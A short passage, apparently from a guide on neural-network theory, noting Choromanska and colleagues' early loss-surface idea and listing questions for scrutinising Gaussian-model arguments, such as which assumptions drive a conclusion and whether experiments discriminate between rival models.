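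The survey *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) credits Choromanska and colleagues with one of the earliest suggestions that larger networks may have simpler loss surfaces, an idea that has held up better than their derivation of it.

### Questions to ask about a Gaussian argument

- Is the conclusion that an effect can happen, that it does happen in real networks, or that it has a certain size? One example is enough for the first, but the others need measurements.
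- Did the theorist know the result before choosing the model? If so, what else does the model predict, and has anyone checked?
- Which assumption does the conclusion depend on most, and what happens if it changes? The Gaussian and binary models of robustness disagree about how much data is needed, even when their means and covariances match.
- Has something that must matter, such as the labels, dropped out of the final formula?
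- Did the experiment cover a case in which the model predicts something that its rivals do not?
- If the theorem were removed from the paper, which of the paper's claims would lose support?
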